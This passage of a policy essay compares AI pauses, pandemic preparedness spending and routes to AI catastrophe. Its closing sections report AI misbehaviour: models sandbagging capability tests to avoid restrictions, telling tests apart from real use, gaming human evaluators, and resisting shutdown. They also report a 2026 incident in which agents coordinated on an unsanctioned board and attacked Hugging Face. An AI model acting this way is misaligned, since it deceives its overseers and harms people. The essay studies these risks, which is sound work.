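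Houlden then lets the planner wait before using an AI that would bring 30% growth. The annual risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% with each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a 5-year pause reduces it to 0.6% and a 13-year pause to 0.27%. Houlden originally concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. He issued a correction in August 2025 because his code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in additional cases.

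His original conclusion therefore understated the case for waiting. In a rough calculation with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, using the AI immediately, for the best length of time, makes the future worth about 1.2% more than never using it. Waiting ten years first raises that gain to about 2.1%. If nobody learned anything during those ten years, waiting would be worse than using it immediately.

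### When the danger comes later

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, doubt that all the danger would come at the start. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Such a system might take over important decisions with goals that seem good for humanity, then cause unforeseen harm years later and resist correction. Their formula for the probability of catastrophe covers both an early and a late failure:

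p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that people build transformative AI, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that, if its goals were right at first, it can't be corrected later. If each probability is 50%, the total probability is 19%.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner acting for all of humanity would do. Full automation might bring growth of 20–30% a year, against 1.75% if people remain in charge. If γ is above 1, as most estimates suggest, the planner would still give up a great deal to remove the risk of extinction. If some of the risk can't be removed, the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI. Only a planner who places unlimited value on extra consumption would reliably accept the risk.

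Growiec and Prettner's basic welfare formula counts consumption and humanity's survival but leaves out longer individual lives, the benefit that most raised Jones's limits on acceptable risk. Someone who expects AI to end ageing could therefore accept their reasoning and still want to build it. They also warn that, in practice, the decision may be made by a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks.

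### Learning before the harm is permanent

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the size of the risk. When people don't know how dangerous a technology is and its harm would be permanent, waiting for information has value in itself. Suppose a new technology would earn $10 billion a year for decades but has a 2% chance of doing $1 trillion of irreversible damage (invented figures). The expected damage is $20 billion, so adopting it now is much better than never adopting it. But if a year of study would show whether it is dangerous, waiting costs about $10 billion and avoids $20 billion of expected damage.

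In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model the adoption of a potentially harmful new technology across many sectors of the economy. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, which they call paradoxical in the published abstract. Unregulated companies adopt the technology at the wrong pace because they don't bear all the damage. Applying one rule to every sector helps but is usually not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively propose taxing machine learning and limiting its use in particular sectors.

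Waiting is useful only if people learn something from it. Gans (2024) examines harms that people discover by using a technology, and finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine learning from waiting and learning from use in one model and recommend an adaptive speed limit. Under this limit, the regulator would cap how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, and revise the cap as evidence comes in.

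The regulator sets the cap at the level of technology it would choose if it were in charge. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to other people, but it can always go slower than the cap allows. If it does, it has probably seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping, and in either case the public benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees a better outcome in the worst case. They also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

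Their theorem doesn't settle how strict the cap should be. Writing in June 2026, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight. They argue that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal.

### Putting defence ahead of danger

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. In *Superintelligence*, he later combined it with the conjecture that people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible, unless scientific progress stops. If so, banning a dangerous technology can only delay it, but the delay may give people enough time to develop a defence first.

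Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive twenty years before the defence against it, and that the risk of existential catastrophe in between is 0.5% a year. The chance of survival is then about 90%. If governments bring the defence forward by ten years and delay the danger by five, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance of survival rises to 97.5%. If they slow all technology to half speed, the gap grows to forty years and the chance of survival falls to 82%. People who favour steering can therefore agree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner that a general slowdown may be harmful.

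Later writers have broadened the idea. In a 2022 paper on differential technology development, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues extend it to inventions that make a dangerous technology safer to use and substitutes that offer the same benefits at less risk. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in 2023 for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

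Andrew Leigh uses a simple formula in his Australian Treasury lecture:

extinction risk = f(A, D)

Risk rises with the stock of dangerous capability (A) and falls with defensive capacity (D). In biology, A includes cheaper DNA synthesis and easier pathogen design, while D includes rapid tests, disease surveillance and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. In AI, A includes greater autonomy, and D includes research on understanding and controlling the systems. Leigh argues that markets favour A because safety is a public good. He wants governments to ask how each new technology affects the hazard rate as well as productivity.

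Leigh says that risk worsens when danger (A) grows faster than defence (D), but this doesn't follow from the formula alone. It would be true if risk were proportional to A/D. If risk were proportional to A/D², however, defence growing by 3% a year would roughly offset danger growing by 6%. This is much the same question as whether spending can reduce the danger in the growth model. Leigh mainly adds a reason to doubt that societies will buy enough defence even if they can afford it.

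Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* weighs the benefits of science for health and income against the danger that new biological knowledge will help people create engineered pandemics. If he leaves out the small chance that such a pandemic ends advanced civilisation, the return to science is strongly positive. If he includes it, the answer depends on how much the long-run future matters and on whose forecasts he uses, because biosecurity specialists and generalist forecasters disagree widely. For people with ordinary time horizons, his estimate is a good argument against slowing science as a whole, but a much weaker one against restricting a few lines of biological research, since most of the benefits of science come from other research.

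### The post-growth argument

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, believe that technology will be hard to steer as long as growth is the economy's main goal. They belong to the post-growth school, whose members want rich countries to aim directly at wellbeing, equality and a healthy environment instead of higher GDP. In their view, competition for profit and market share gives AI companies strong incentives to put speed before safety, and an advanced AI that pursued endless growth might treat people as resources to use up.

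O'Neill and colleagues propose "satisficing" instead of maximising. Satisficing means meeting several minimum standards at once without taking any single goal to an extreme. For AI, this would involve capping data-centre energy or total computing power, and favouring tools that help people with particular problems over agents that make decisions for them. They also propose turning the core AI laboratories into non-profit bodies, or moving the work to an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

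The strongest part of this argument is about incentives. Leigh favours growth, yet he too thinks competition rewards capability more than safety. A cap on computing power would restrain developers whatever their motives. It is less clear that ending the pursuit of growth would make AI safe. Governments also compete for military advantage, and OpenAI's early history as a non-profit suggests that non-profit status doesn't prevent a race. O'Neill and colleagues don't estimate how much their reforms would lower existential risk. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, people whose incomes stop rising will be less willing to pay for protection. A government could adopt computing caps and favour AI tools over agents without giving up growth.

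### Which technologies are defensive?

Steering works only if officials can tell which inventions will protect people, but many inventions can do both good and harm. Leigh notes that better biological modelling can help design both vaccines and pathogens, and that faster DNA synthesis is useful for medical research and malicious experiments.

Restrictions can also block useful inventions. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law, so a rule meant to protect patients may have kept some of them from getting a better implant.

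These difficulties are greater for some technologies than for others. An attacker would probably gain little from better ventilation, protective masks or wastewater monitoring, so governments can support measures like these with some confidence. They need much better evidence before restricting a technology with large benefits and uncertain dangers.

### Rivals who don't slow down

Growiec and Prettner compare AI development to a game in which every player would be better off if all held back, but none can trust the others to do so. They write that even if the United States solved this problem at home, the effort would fail without cooperation from China and other countries.

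How much a unilateral slowdown helps depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. A country with a two-year lead can spend one of those years on safety and still develop the technology first. If its lead is six months, a year's pause puts a rival in front, and the world is safer only if the rival is more careful or the pause produces safety methods that the rival also uses. The leader can therefore slow down only for a limited time, and doing so helps most when the technology is close to becoming dangerous and researchers know how to use the time.

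The objection is much weaker against speeding up defence. A country that develops a better vaccine or a way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems doesn't need its rivals' consent, and it may want them to copy the result.

### The lives lost to delay

A delay also postpones the benefits, and poor people may lose the most from that. In Jones's first model, at γ = 2, an AI with a 2% annual risk of extinction isn't worth using for the average American. Someone who consumes half as much would want to use it, because higher consumption matters more to them. But extinction would kill both, so the poorer person can't take the risk without imposing it on the richer one.

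Delaying AI would do much more harm if AI could prevent disease and ageing. On Jones's assumption that it halves the death rate, a safe AI would prevent about 40 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. A one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point to save as many people now alive. If a year of safety research cut the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives in expectation, twice as many as the delay would lose. If it cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save 8 million, and the delay would do more harm than good for people alive today. Those who also want to protect future generations could still think the delay worthwhile.

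## The case for putting pandemic preparedness first

The case for putting pandemic preparedness first is that pandemics keep happening, researchers already know several ways to limit them, and the measures can pay for themselves even if no disease ever threatens human survival. These measures also avoid many of the problems of steering technology, since a country can install air filters or test sewage for disease without giving up a valuable invention.

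*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) attributes the largest death tolls in human history to disease. The 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed an estimated 25 million, over a tenth of humanity at the time. Smallpox killed perhaps 500 million people in the twentieth century, before health workers eradicated it in a campaign that cost less than $300 million. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so estimates of that risk depend much more on argument.

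### What another COVID-19 would cost

In a note to their paper, Shulman and Thornley work out what the United States should pay to make another pandemic like COVID-19 less likely. They multiply the loss by the reduction in its annual probability:

$16 trillion × 0.002 = $32 billion a year

Pandemics this bad have come about once a century, which suggests an annual chance of roughly 1%, so cutting that by 0.2 percentage points means preventing one in five. Shulman and Thornley think this is easily achievable but don't show it in detail. They get some support from a World Bank estimate, cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

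The $16 trillion estimate comes from the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, who in October 2020 expected 625,000 American deaths. The confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021) gives a range that starts at $3.2 trillion, which would make the same cut in risk worth only $6.4 billion a year. But the $3.2 trillion covers only economic losses. At the Department of Transportation's 2021 value of $11.8 million per life, 1.2 million deaths alone come to about $14 trillion, so $16 trillion is the better guide for a government that uses the value of a statistical life.

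The biological measures in Shulman and Thornley's package cost about $30 billion a year, so they only just pass a cost-benefit test if they cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Two-fifths of that money would go to the largest version of a national system for detecting new diseases. Replacing it with the $100 million-a-year system that IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2025 would lower the total to about $18 billion a year, but the smaller system would cover much less.

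This calculation counts only American losses and leaves out anything worse than COVID-19. Its great advantage is that people can accept it without forecasting an unprecedented event.

### The chance of extinction

Preventing another COVID-19 would do little to reduce existential risk if no pandemic could end civilisation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of extinction from biological threats in three ways.

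In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, the median participant gave natural pandemics a 0.05% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and engineered pandemics a 2% chance.

Their second method starts with laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this estimate to include deliberate misuse, then multiply the result by four to include other countries. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to an existential catastrophe, a number they call somewhat arbitrary.

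The third method extrapolates from past terrorism and war. For chemical and biological terrorism, the chance that an attack causes more than x casualties falls roughly as 1/√x, so attacks a hundred times as large are a tenth as common. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is about 1 in 71,000. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks on that scale lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.5 in a million.

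This last method extrapolates from small attacks to an event far larger than any on record. It also assumes that every year has an attack with casualties, although Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that many recorded attacks were hoaxes or hurt nobody. On the other hand, the second and third methods leave out future advances in biotechnology, which the authors consider the main source of risk.

### What a life-year costs

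To compare the cost of lowering these risks with other spending, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a simple formula:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

The calculation uses the cost of a programme (C), the number of catastrophes expected in a century (N), the life-years lost in each one (L), and the share of the risk that the programme removes (R). It assumes that better health systems would cost $250 billion over a century and prevent 20% of the harm from ordinary biological attacks. It assumes they would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because people who wanted to cause extinction would probably try to defeat medical defences.

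They set L at about 10^16 life-years by assuming that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for another 1.6 million years. With the terrorism estimate, the programme saves an expected 14 billion life-years (0.00014 × 10^16 × 0.01), at about $18 each.

| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, counting all future lives | Cost per life-year at a 5% discount rate |
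|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

The headline result, roughly 10 cents to tens of dollars per life-year, depends above all on the figure of 10^16 future life-years (L). If L covered only the 7 billion people alive in 2017, with 50 years left each, it would be almost 29,000 times smaller, and even the lowest cost would rise from 13 cents to about $3,600. With discounting, the programme costs more per life-year under the second and third methods than ordinary health care, for which rich countries commonly pay up to $100,000 per life-year. The result also depends on the 1% reduction, which is a guess. If the true figure were 0.01%, every cost in the table would be a hundred times higher.

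Millett and Snyder-Beattie find that reducing the risk of extinction is at least 100 times cheaper per life-year than reducing the risk of deliberate attacks that kill at most 100,000 people. They leave natural pandemics out of this comparison. Suppose that one natural pandemic a century kills 15 million people who would each have lived another ten years (invented figures), and that the same $250 billion programme prevents a fifth of the harm. The programme would then cost about $8,300 per life-year, without counting anyone in the distant future. People who discount the future therefore have a good reason to fund it, but on two of the three methods that reason is the harm from ordinary pandemics rather than the risk of extinction.

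### Could a disease kill everyone?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that a pandemic could cause human extinction. A disease would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and spread despite every attempt to contain it. Natural selection may also work against the deadliest diseases, since a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that these arguments make extinction unlikely, but point to cases that came close. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought several new diseases at about the same time. Disease has also wiped out some amphibians and a species of rat on Christmas Island. Yet even a 98% loss worldwide would leave 160 million survivors. A disease that people design or spread on purpose is a more plausible cause of extinction, or of a collapse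 with no recovery. State weapons programmes have had the skill to cause such a disaster but no evident wish to end humanity. The few groups that did want to end humanity have lacked that skill, though biotechnology may make it easier to acquire.

The case for putting pandemics first is strong among global catastrophes but weaker among existential risks. For existential risk, the measures that matter are those that would still work against a previously unknown disease.

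### Detecting an outbreak early

The US national wastewater system tests sewage for a list of known pathogens. It covers more than 1,300 treatment sites serving 147 million people and costs about $125 million a year, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. In Oregon, researchers tested stored samples and found measles in sewage collected about ten weeks before doctors reported the first cases.

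*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if another pandemic like COVID-19 broke out, a wastewater surveillance system would bring net benefits of almost $1,500 per person within a year. For 330 million people, that is almost $500 billion. If the annual chance of such a pandemic is 1%, the system is worth almost $5 billion a year, about 40 times its budget. These benefits depend on officials acting on the results.

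A test that checks for a fixed list of known pathogens can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Computers compare these fragments with the genetic sequences of known organisms, and can also search for sequences that keep becoming more common at the same site. Cases of a spreading disease grow exponentially at first, so this pattern can reveal an outbreak before anyone has identified the pathogen.

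The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium proposed a network of this kind in 2021, in several sizes. IFP later designed the much smaller system mentioned above, which focuses on international travellers and patients who test negative for known diseases.

| Proposed US system | Where it collects samples | Set-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Nasal swabs at 20 airports, aircraft wastewater at 6, clinical laboratories | Included in annual cost | Up to $100 million |
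| Observatory pilot | 328 ports of entry, 378 water basins | $760 million | $700 million |
| Smaller observatory | The pilot's sites, 314 cities, 450 airports | $5.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Largest observatory | 328 ports of entry, 2,264 watersheds, 1,521 towns and cities, 900 airports | $18.4 billion | $10.4 billion |

The observatory would also monitor rivers for invasive species and crop diseases, which explains part of its cost. IFP estimates that its airport swabs could detect a new respiratory disease before it infected 0.015% of air travellers. If that is right, about 1% of the price of the largest system may buy most of the benefit for human health. But the estimate comes from a simulation, and the sampling would be poor at detecting an outbreak that began far from any airport.

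Speed is the main weakness at present. In August 2026, SecureBio, the nonprofit that now runs the observatory project, needed 14 days to get from a sample to a usable result. It had just received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut this to three days. If infections double every four days, raising the alarm 11 days earlier means the outbreak is about a seventh as large at that point.

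*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) modeled a deployed military population to compare continuous environmental sampling with sequencing prompted by patients' symptoms or by wearable sensors. In the model, environmental sampling improved detection most. Its advantage was smaller when the disease spread very easily or when most infected people had symptoms, because doctors would then notice the outbreak soon anyway.

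### Clean air, masks and safer laboratories

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps work against airborne diseases, known or unknown. In a well-mixed room, tripling the rate at which clean air replaces stale air cuts the concentration of infectious particles to about a third. Suppose each infected person infects 2.4 others on average, half of them in buildings that get this improvement. The average then falls to about 1.6, which slows the outbreak a good deal but doesn't stop it.

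People in buildings with clean air also catch colds and influenza less often, so owners benefit even in years without a pandemic. At an assumed $500 for each of 3 million classrooms, portable filters for American schools would cost $1.5 billion, plus electricity and replacement filters.

Respirators protect the wearer wherever the air is contaminated. In a severe pandemic, their most important users would be the people who keep food, water, power and hospitals running, since a breakdown in those services could kill many people who would otherwise survive. At an assumed $40 each, reusable respirators for 50 million essential workers would cost $2 billion. That is a modest sum for protection that would work from the first day of a pandemic, but respirators help only if they fit and workers can get them in time.

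Better training, equipment and risk assessment in laboratories prevent outbreaks at the source. Based on Gryphon Scientific's figures, if a laboratory pandemic cost the United States as much as COVID-19, the expected loss from American accidents would be between $320 million and $16 billion a year. Halving the risk would be worth between $160 million and $8 billion a year. The fiftyfold range makes it hard to say how much to spend, but even $160 million a year would pay for a substantial programme of inspection and training.

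Preventing deliberate releases can also be cheap. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had a support staff of three and a budget under $1 million a year in 2017. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. Toby Ord recommends raising the convention's budget to $80 million. But more staff can't make a secretive government cooperate, and the treaty would also need powers to investigate suspected breaches. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can also stop an attack before it begins.

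### Vaccines in 100 days

Manufacturers can do much of the work on a vaccine before they know which pathogen it must target. With a vaccine platform such as mRNA, they keep the same production method and change only the genetic instructions for each disease. Researchers can also develop prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, then adapt one when a related virus appears.

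The first COVID-19 vaccine authorised after full trials came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a goal of 100 days for vaccines, tests and treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, asked donors for $3.5 billion for 2022–26 to pursue this and related aims.

Even 100 days may be too long. If 1,000 people are infected when the clock starts and infections keep doubling every four days, the total would exceed the world's population before day 100. People would change their behaviour and slow the epidemic, but a very severe disease could still do most of its damage within 100 days. The goal is also only to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production by then, and vaccinating billions of people takes much longer. SecureBio calls new vaccines and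 treatments "unacceptably slow" as a defence against an unknown pandemic, and favours physical barriers to infection.

Barriers and vaccines complement each other. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the 1,000 infections would grow to 32,000 by day 100, and a vaccine could still save nearly everyone. Without a vaccine, people might have to keep up those precautions for years. The argument about speed therefore supports funding barriers and early detection first, but not abandoning vaccines.

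### The unfinished pandemic treaty

Fast vaccine development also requires countries to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed its most contentious part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

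Developing countries don't want to hand over samples and then wait longer than others for vaccines, as many did during COVID-19. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the September 2026 talks raised the issue of contracts with drug companies, and that developing countries wanted these to be binding. Richer countries have pressed for anonymous access to genetic sequences, but Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* points out that nobody can make the user of a sequence share the resulting vaccine without knowing who the user is.

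Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with some progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow before the new deadline in May 2027. The United States, whose companies make many of the world's vaccines, left the WHO in January 2026 and would not be bound by the result.

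The treaty might save many lives in an ordinary pandemic by getting vaccines to poor countries sooner. Its effect on extinction risk is probably smaller, because countries would share samples only after someone had found the disease, and a government that had released it would have a strong reason to hide its samples.

### What governments are paying for

American officials think their country is badly underprepared. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the US agency responsible for preparedness, puts the need for vaccines, drugs, tests and stockpiles at about $53.5 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Flat funding would provide $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The estimate of need is the agencies' professional judgment, and they have an incentive to estimate generously.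 The health policy researcher Prashant Yadav told CIDRAP that the budget lacks a cohesive plan of action.

The officials estimate that medical development and the national stockpile alone need $15.8 billion for 2027, but ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* seeks only $3.3 billion for the whole agency, $355 million less than in 2026. The administration has also proposed cutting funding for the wastewater system from $125 million to $25 million a year. Congress may not agree, since it rejected a 40% cut to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 2026 and left that agency with $9.2 billion, almost the same as before (Faust 2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*).

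Foreign aid also favors familiar diseases. The Senate's 2027 bill would raise the State Department's global health budget by $283 million to $9.7 billion, but the whole increase would go to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria (KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026)).

Critics can fairly object that much of a general pandemic budget has little to do with the worst cases. An influenza vaccine, for example, may save many lives but do nothing against an engineered disease. The consortium complained in 2021 that most of America's small biosecurity budget was spent on anthrax and similar threats, which can't cause a pandemic because they don't spread from person to person.

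The historical record makes pandemic spending easy to justify, but it also steers that spending towards diseases governments already know. A funder concerned with extinction would do better to pay for what this spending misses. IFP's detection system would cost about 0.5% of what the agencies say they need each year, and it would help in an ordinary influenza season as well as against a new disease.

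## How narrow AI and AGI differ as sources of risk

Pandemic measures all address infectious diseases that spread between people, whereas "AI risk" covers events that have much less in common. A terrorist might use a chatbot to plan an attack, an AI system might resist its makers' attempts to switch it off, or a government with advanced AI might no longer need its citizens' cooperation. A policy that prevents one of these may do nothing about the others, and some policies reduce one danger by increasing another.

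### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

A narrow AI such as a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to write an email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) contrasts specialised systems like this with general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks. More than 100 experts contributed to this evidence review.

AGI is a higher standard, though definitions differ on how high. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the term for capabilities comparable to human intelligence. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) requires a system to be as capable as humans at any task, while looser definitions require this only for most cognitive tasks. A model that proves theorems but can't count the objects in a photograph fails Thompson's definition but might meet the looser one. Superintelligence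 means AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans.

The line between narrow and general AI has never been sharp. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to related tasks. But someone worried about AI escaping human control could reasonably call it narrow.

General-purpose models have become harder to distinguish from AGI in the past year. They now prove major theorems and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in 2025, report that agents could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because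 an agent may finish some week-long tasks and still fail at many shorter ones. Even so, descriptions of agents from 2025 are a poor guide to what they can do now.

A government can better judge how dangerous a model is by asking which harmful tasks it can do, how long it can act without supervision and what people have connected it to than by asking whether it counts as AGI. A mediocre general agent that controls a power grid is more dangerous than a superhuman chess program, which is harmless.

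### Bad actors and alien intelligence

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) distinguishes two versions of existential risk from AI. In the "bad actors" version, someone uses AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a lethal virus. Jones notes that nuclear weapons are manageable because so few people have them. In the "alien intelligence" version, the AI itself is the danger. Jones asks how people would react to a spaceship near Pluto on its way to Earth, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves.

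Access controls do more against the misuse of an AI than against an AI with unintended aims. Suppose that a billion people can use a model capable of helping with mass murder, and that one person in 100 million would try it (invented figures). About ten people would then make the attempt. If the developer restricts the dangerous functions to 1,000 vetted scientists, the expected number of attempts falls to 0.00001. But if training has given the model aims that its makers didn't intend, restricting access doesn't change those aims, and the vetted scientists might be the people who connect the model to laboratory equipment.

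Making a model obedient has the opposite weakness. A model that always carried out its user's intentions would be very unlikely to escape human control, but it would also carry out a terrorist's intentions.

Jones suggests that developers might reduce the risk by focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research. This would help a great deal against an alien intelligence, since a specialised biology model is unlikely to take over a country. It would help less against bad actors, who could do harm with a tool that is very good at biology even if it can't do anything else.

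### Other routes to catastrophe

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) lists large-scale social harms alongside malicious use and irreversible loss of control. Some of the social harms involve neither terrorists nor rogue machines. The table compares the main routes to catastrophe. Its entries on warnings and recovery are judgements, since most of these events have never happened.

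| Route | Who or what causes the harm | Is AGI necessary? | Warning shots | Recovery | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse in biological or cyber attacks | Criminals, terrorists or states | No | Common for cyberattacks, rare for biological ones | Likely, except from the worst pandemics | Access controls, DNA screening, cybersecurity, pandemic defences |
| Errors in nuclear command | A faulty system and officers who trust it | No | False alarms | Likely but slow after most nuclear wars | Human control of launches, more time to check warnings |
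| Loss of control | An AI system with unintended aims | Probably, or something close to it | Likely, unless systems learn to hide their behaviour | Perhaps impossible | Alignment research, monitoring, limits on what agents may do |
| Concentration of power | A small group that controls advanced AI | Probably | Easy to mistake for ordinary success | Difficult once rulers don't need public cooperation | Competition policy, courts, legislative oversight |
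| Gradual erosion of human influence | Many separate decisions to rely on AI | No | Many small signs | Easier early than late | Monitoring across sectors, keeping human skills and alternatives |

### AI as a tool for other disasters

Cyberattacks provide the clearest evidence of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. A cyberattack is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, but it could cut off power, water and communications during another emergency.

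Biological misuse may come with less warning. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed nine people. He concludes that the attackers lacked capability. If AI provides that capability, a group could go from failed attempts to a mass-casualty attack with no smaller disaster in between to alert governments. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

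Access controls also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall these open-weight models, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. The only defences left after publication are those outside the model, such as DNA screening and secure software.

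AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe without a malicious user or a very capable system. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI system that analysed such warnings faster would be useful, but officers might have less time or inclination to doubt it. Better alignment research would do little to reduce this risk, but governments can address it directly by keeping humans in charge of launch decisions and giving them more time to decide.

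### AI that escapes human control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gives them the opportunity.

AI systems can develop harmful tendencies that nobody intended. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A more capable system could pursue a mistaken goal much more effectively. It may also acquire resources and avoid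 shutdown, because both are useful for almost any goal.

Experts disagree sharply about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities it would require, but not at levels that would allow it. They thought that the systems could not yet operate autonomously for sustained periods.

Later events have weakened that reassurance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

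The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the incident. Its main conclusion, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control. It uses a broader definition, under which people lose control whenever they can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By the stricter February definition, the incident was only a warning, since people did stop it. The two assessments aren't fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the earlier review and co-chairs the panel.

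More warnings of this kind are likely, but governments can't rely on them. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. If models get better at this, a dangerous system might look safer than a less capable one.

### Would a superintelligence have reasons to spare people?

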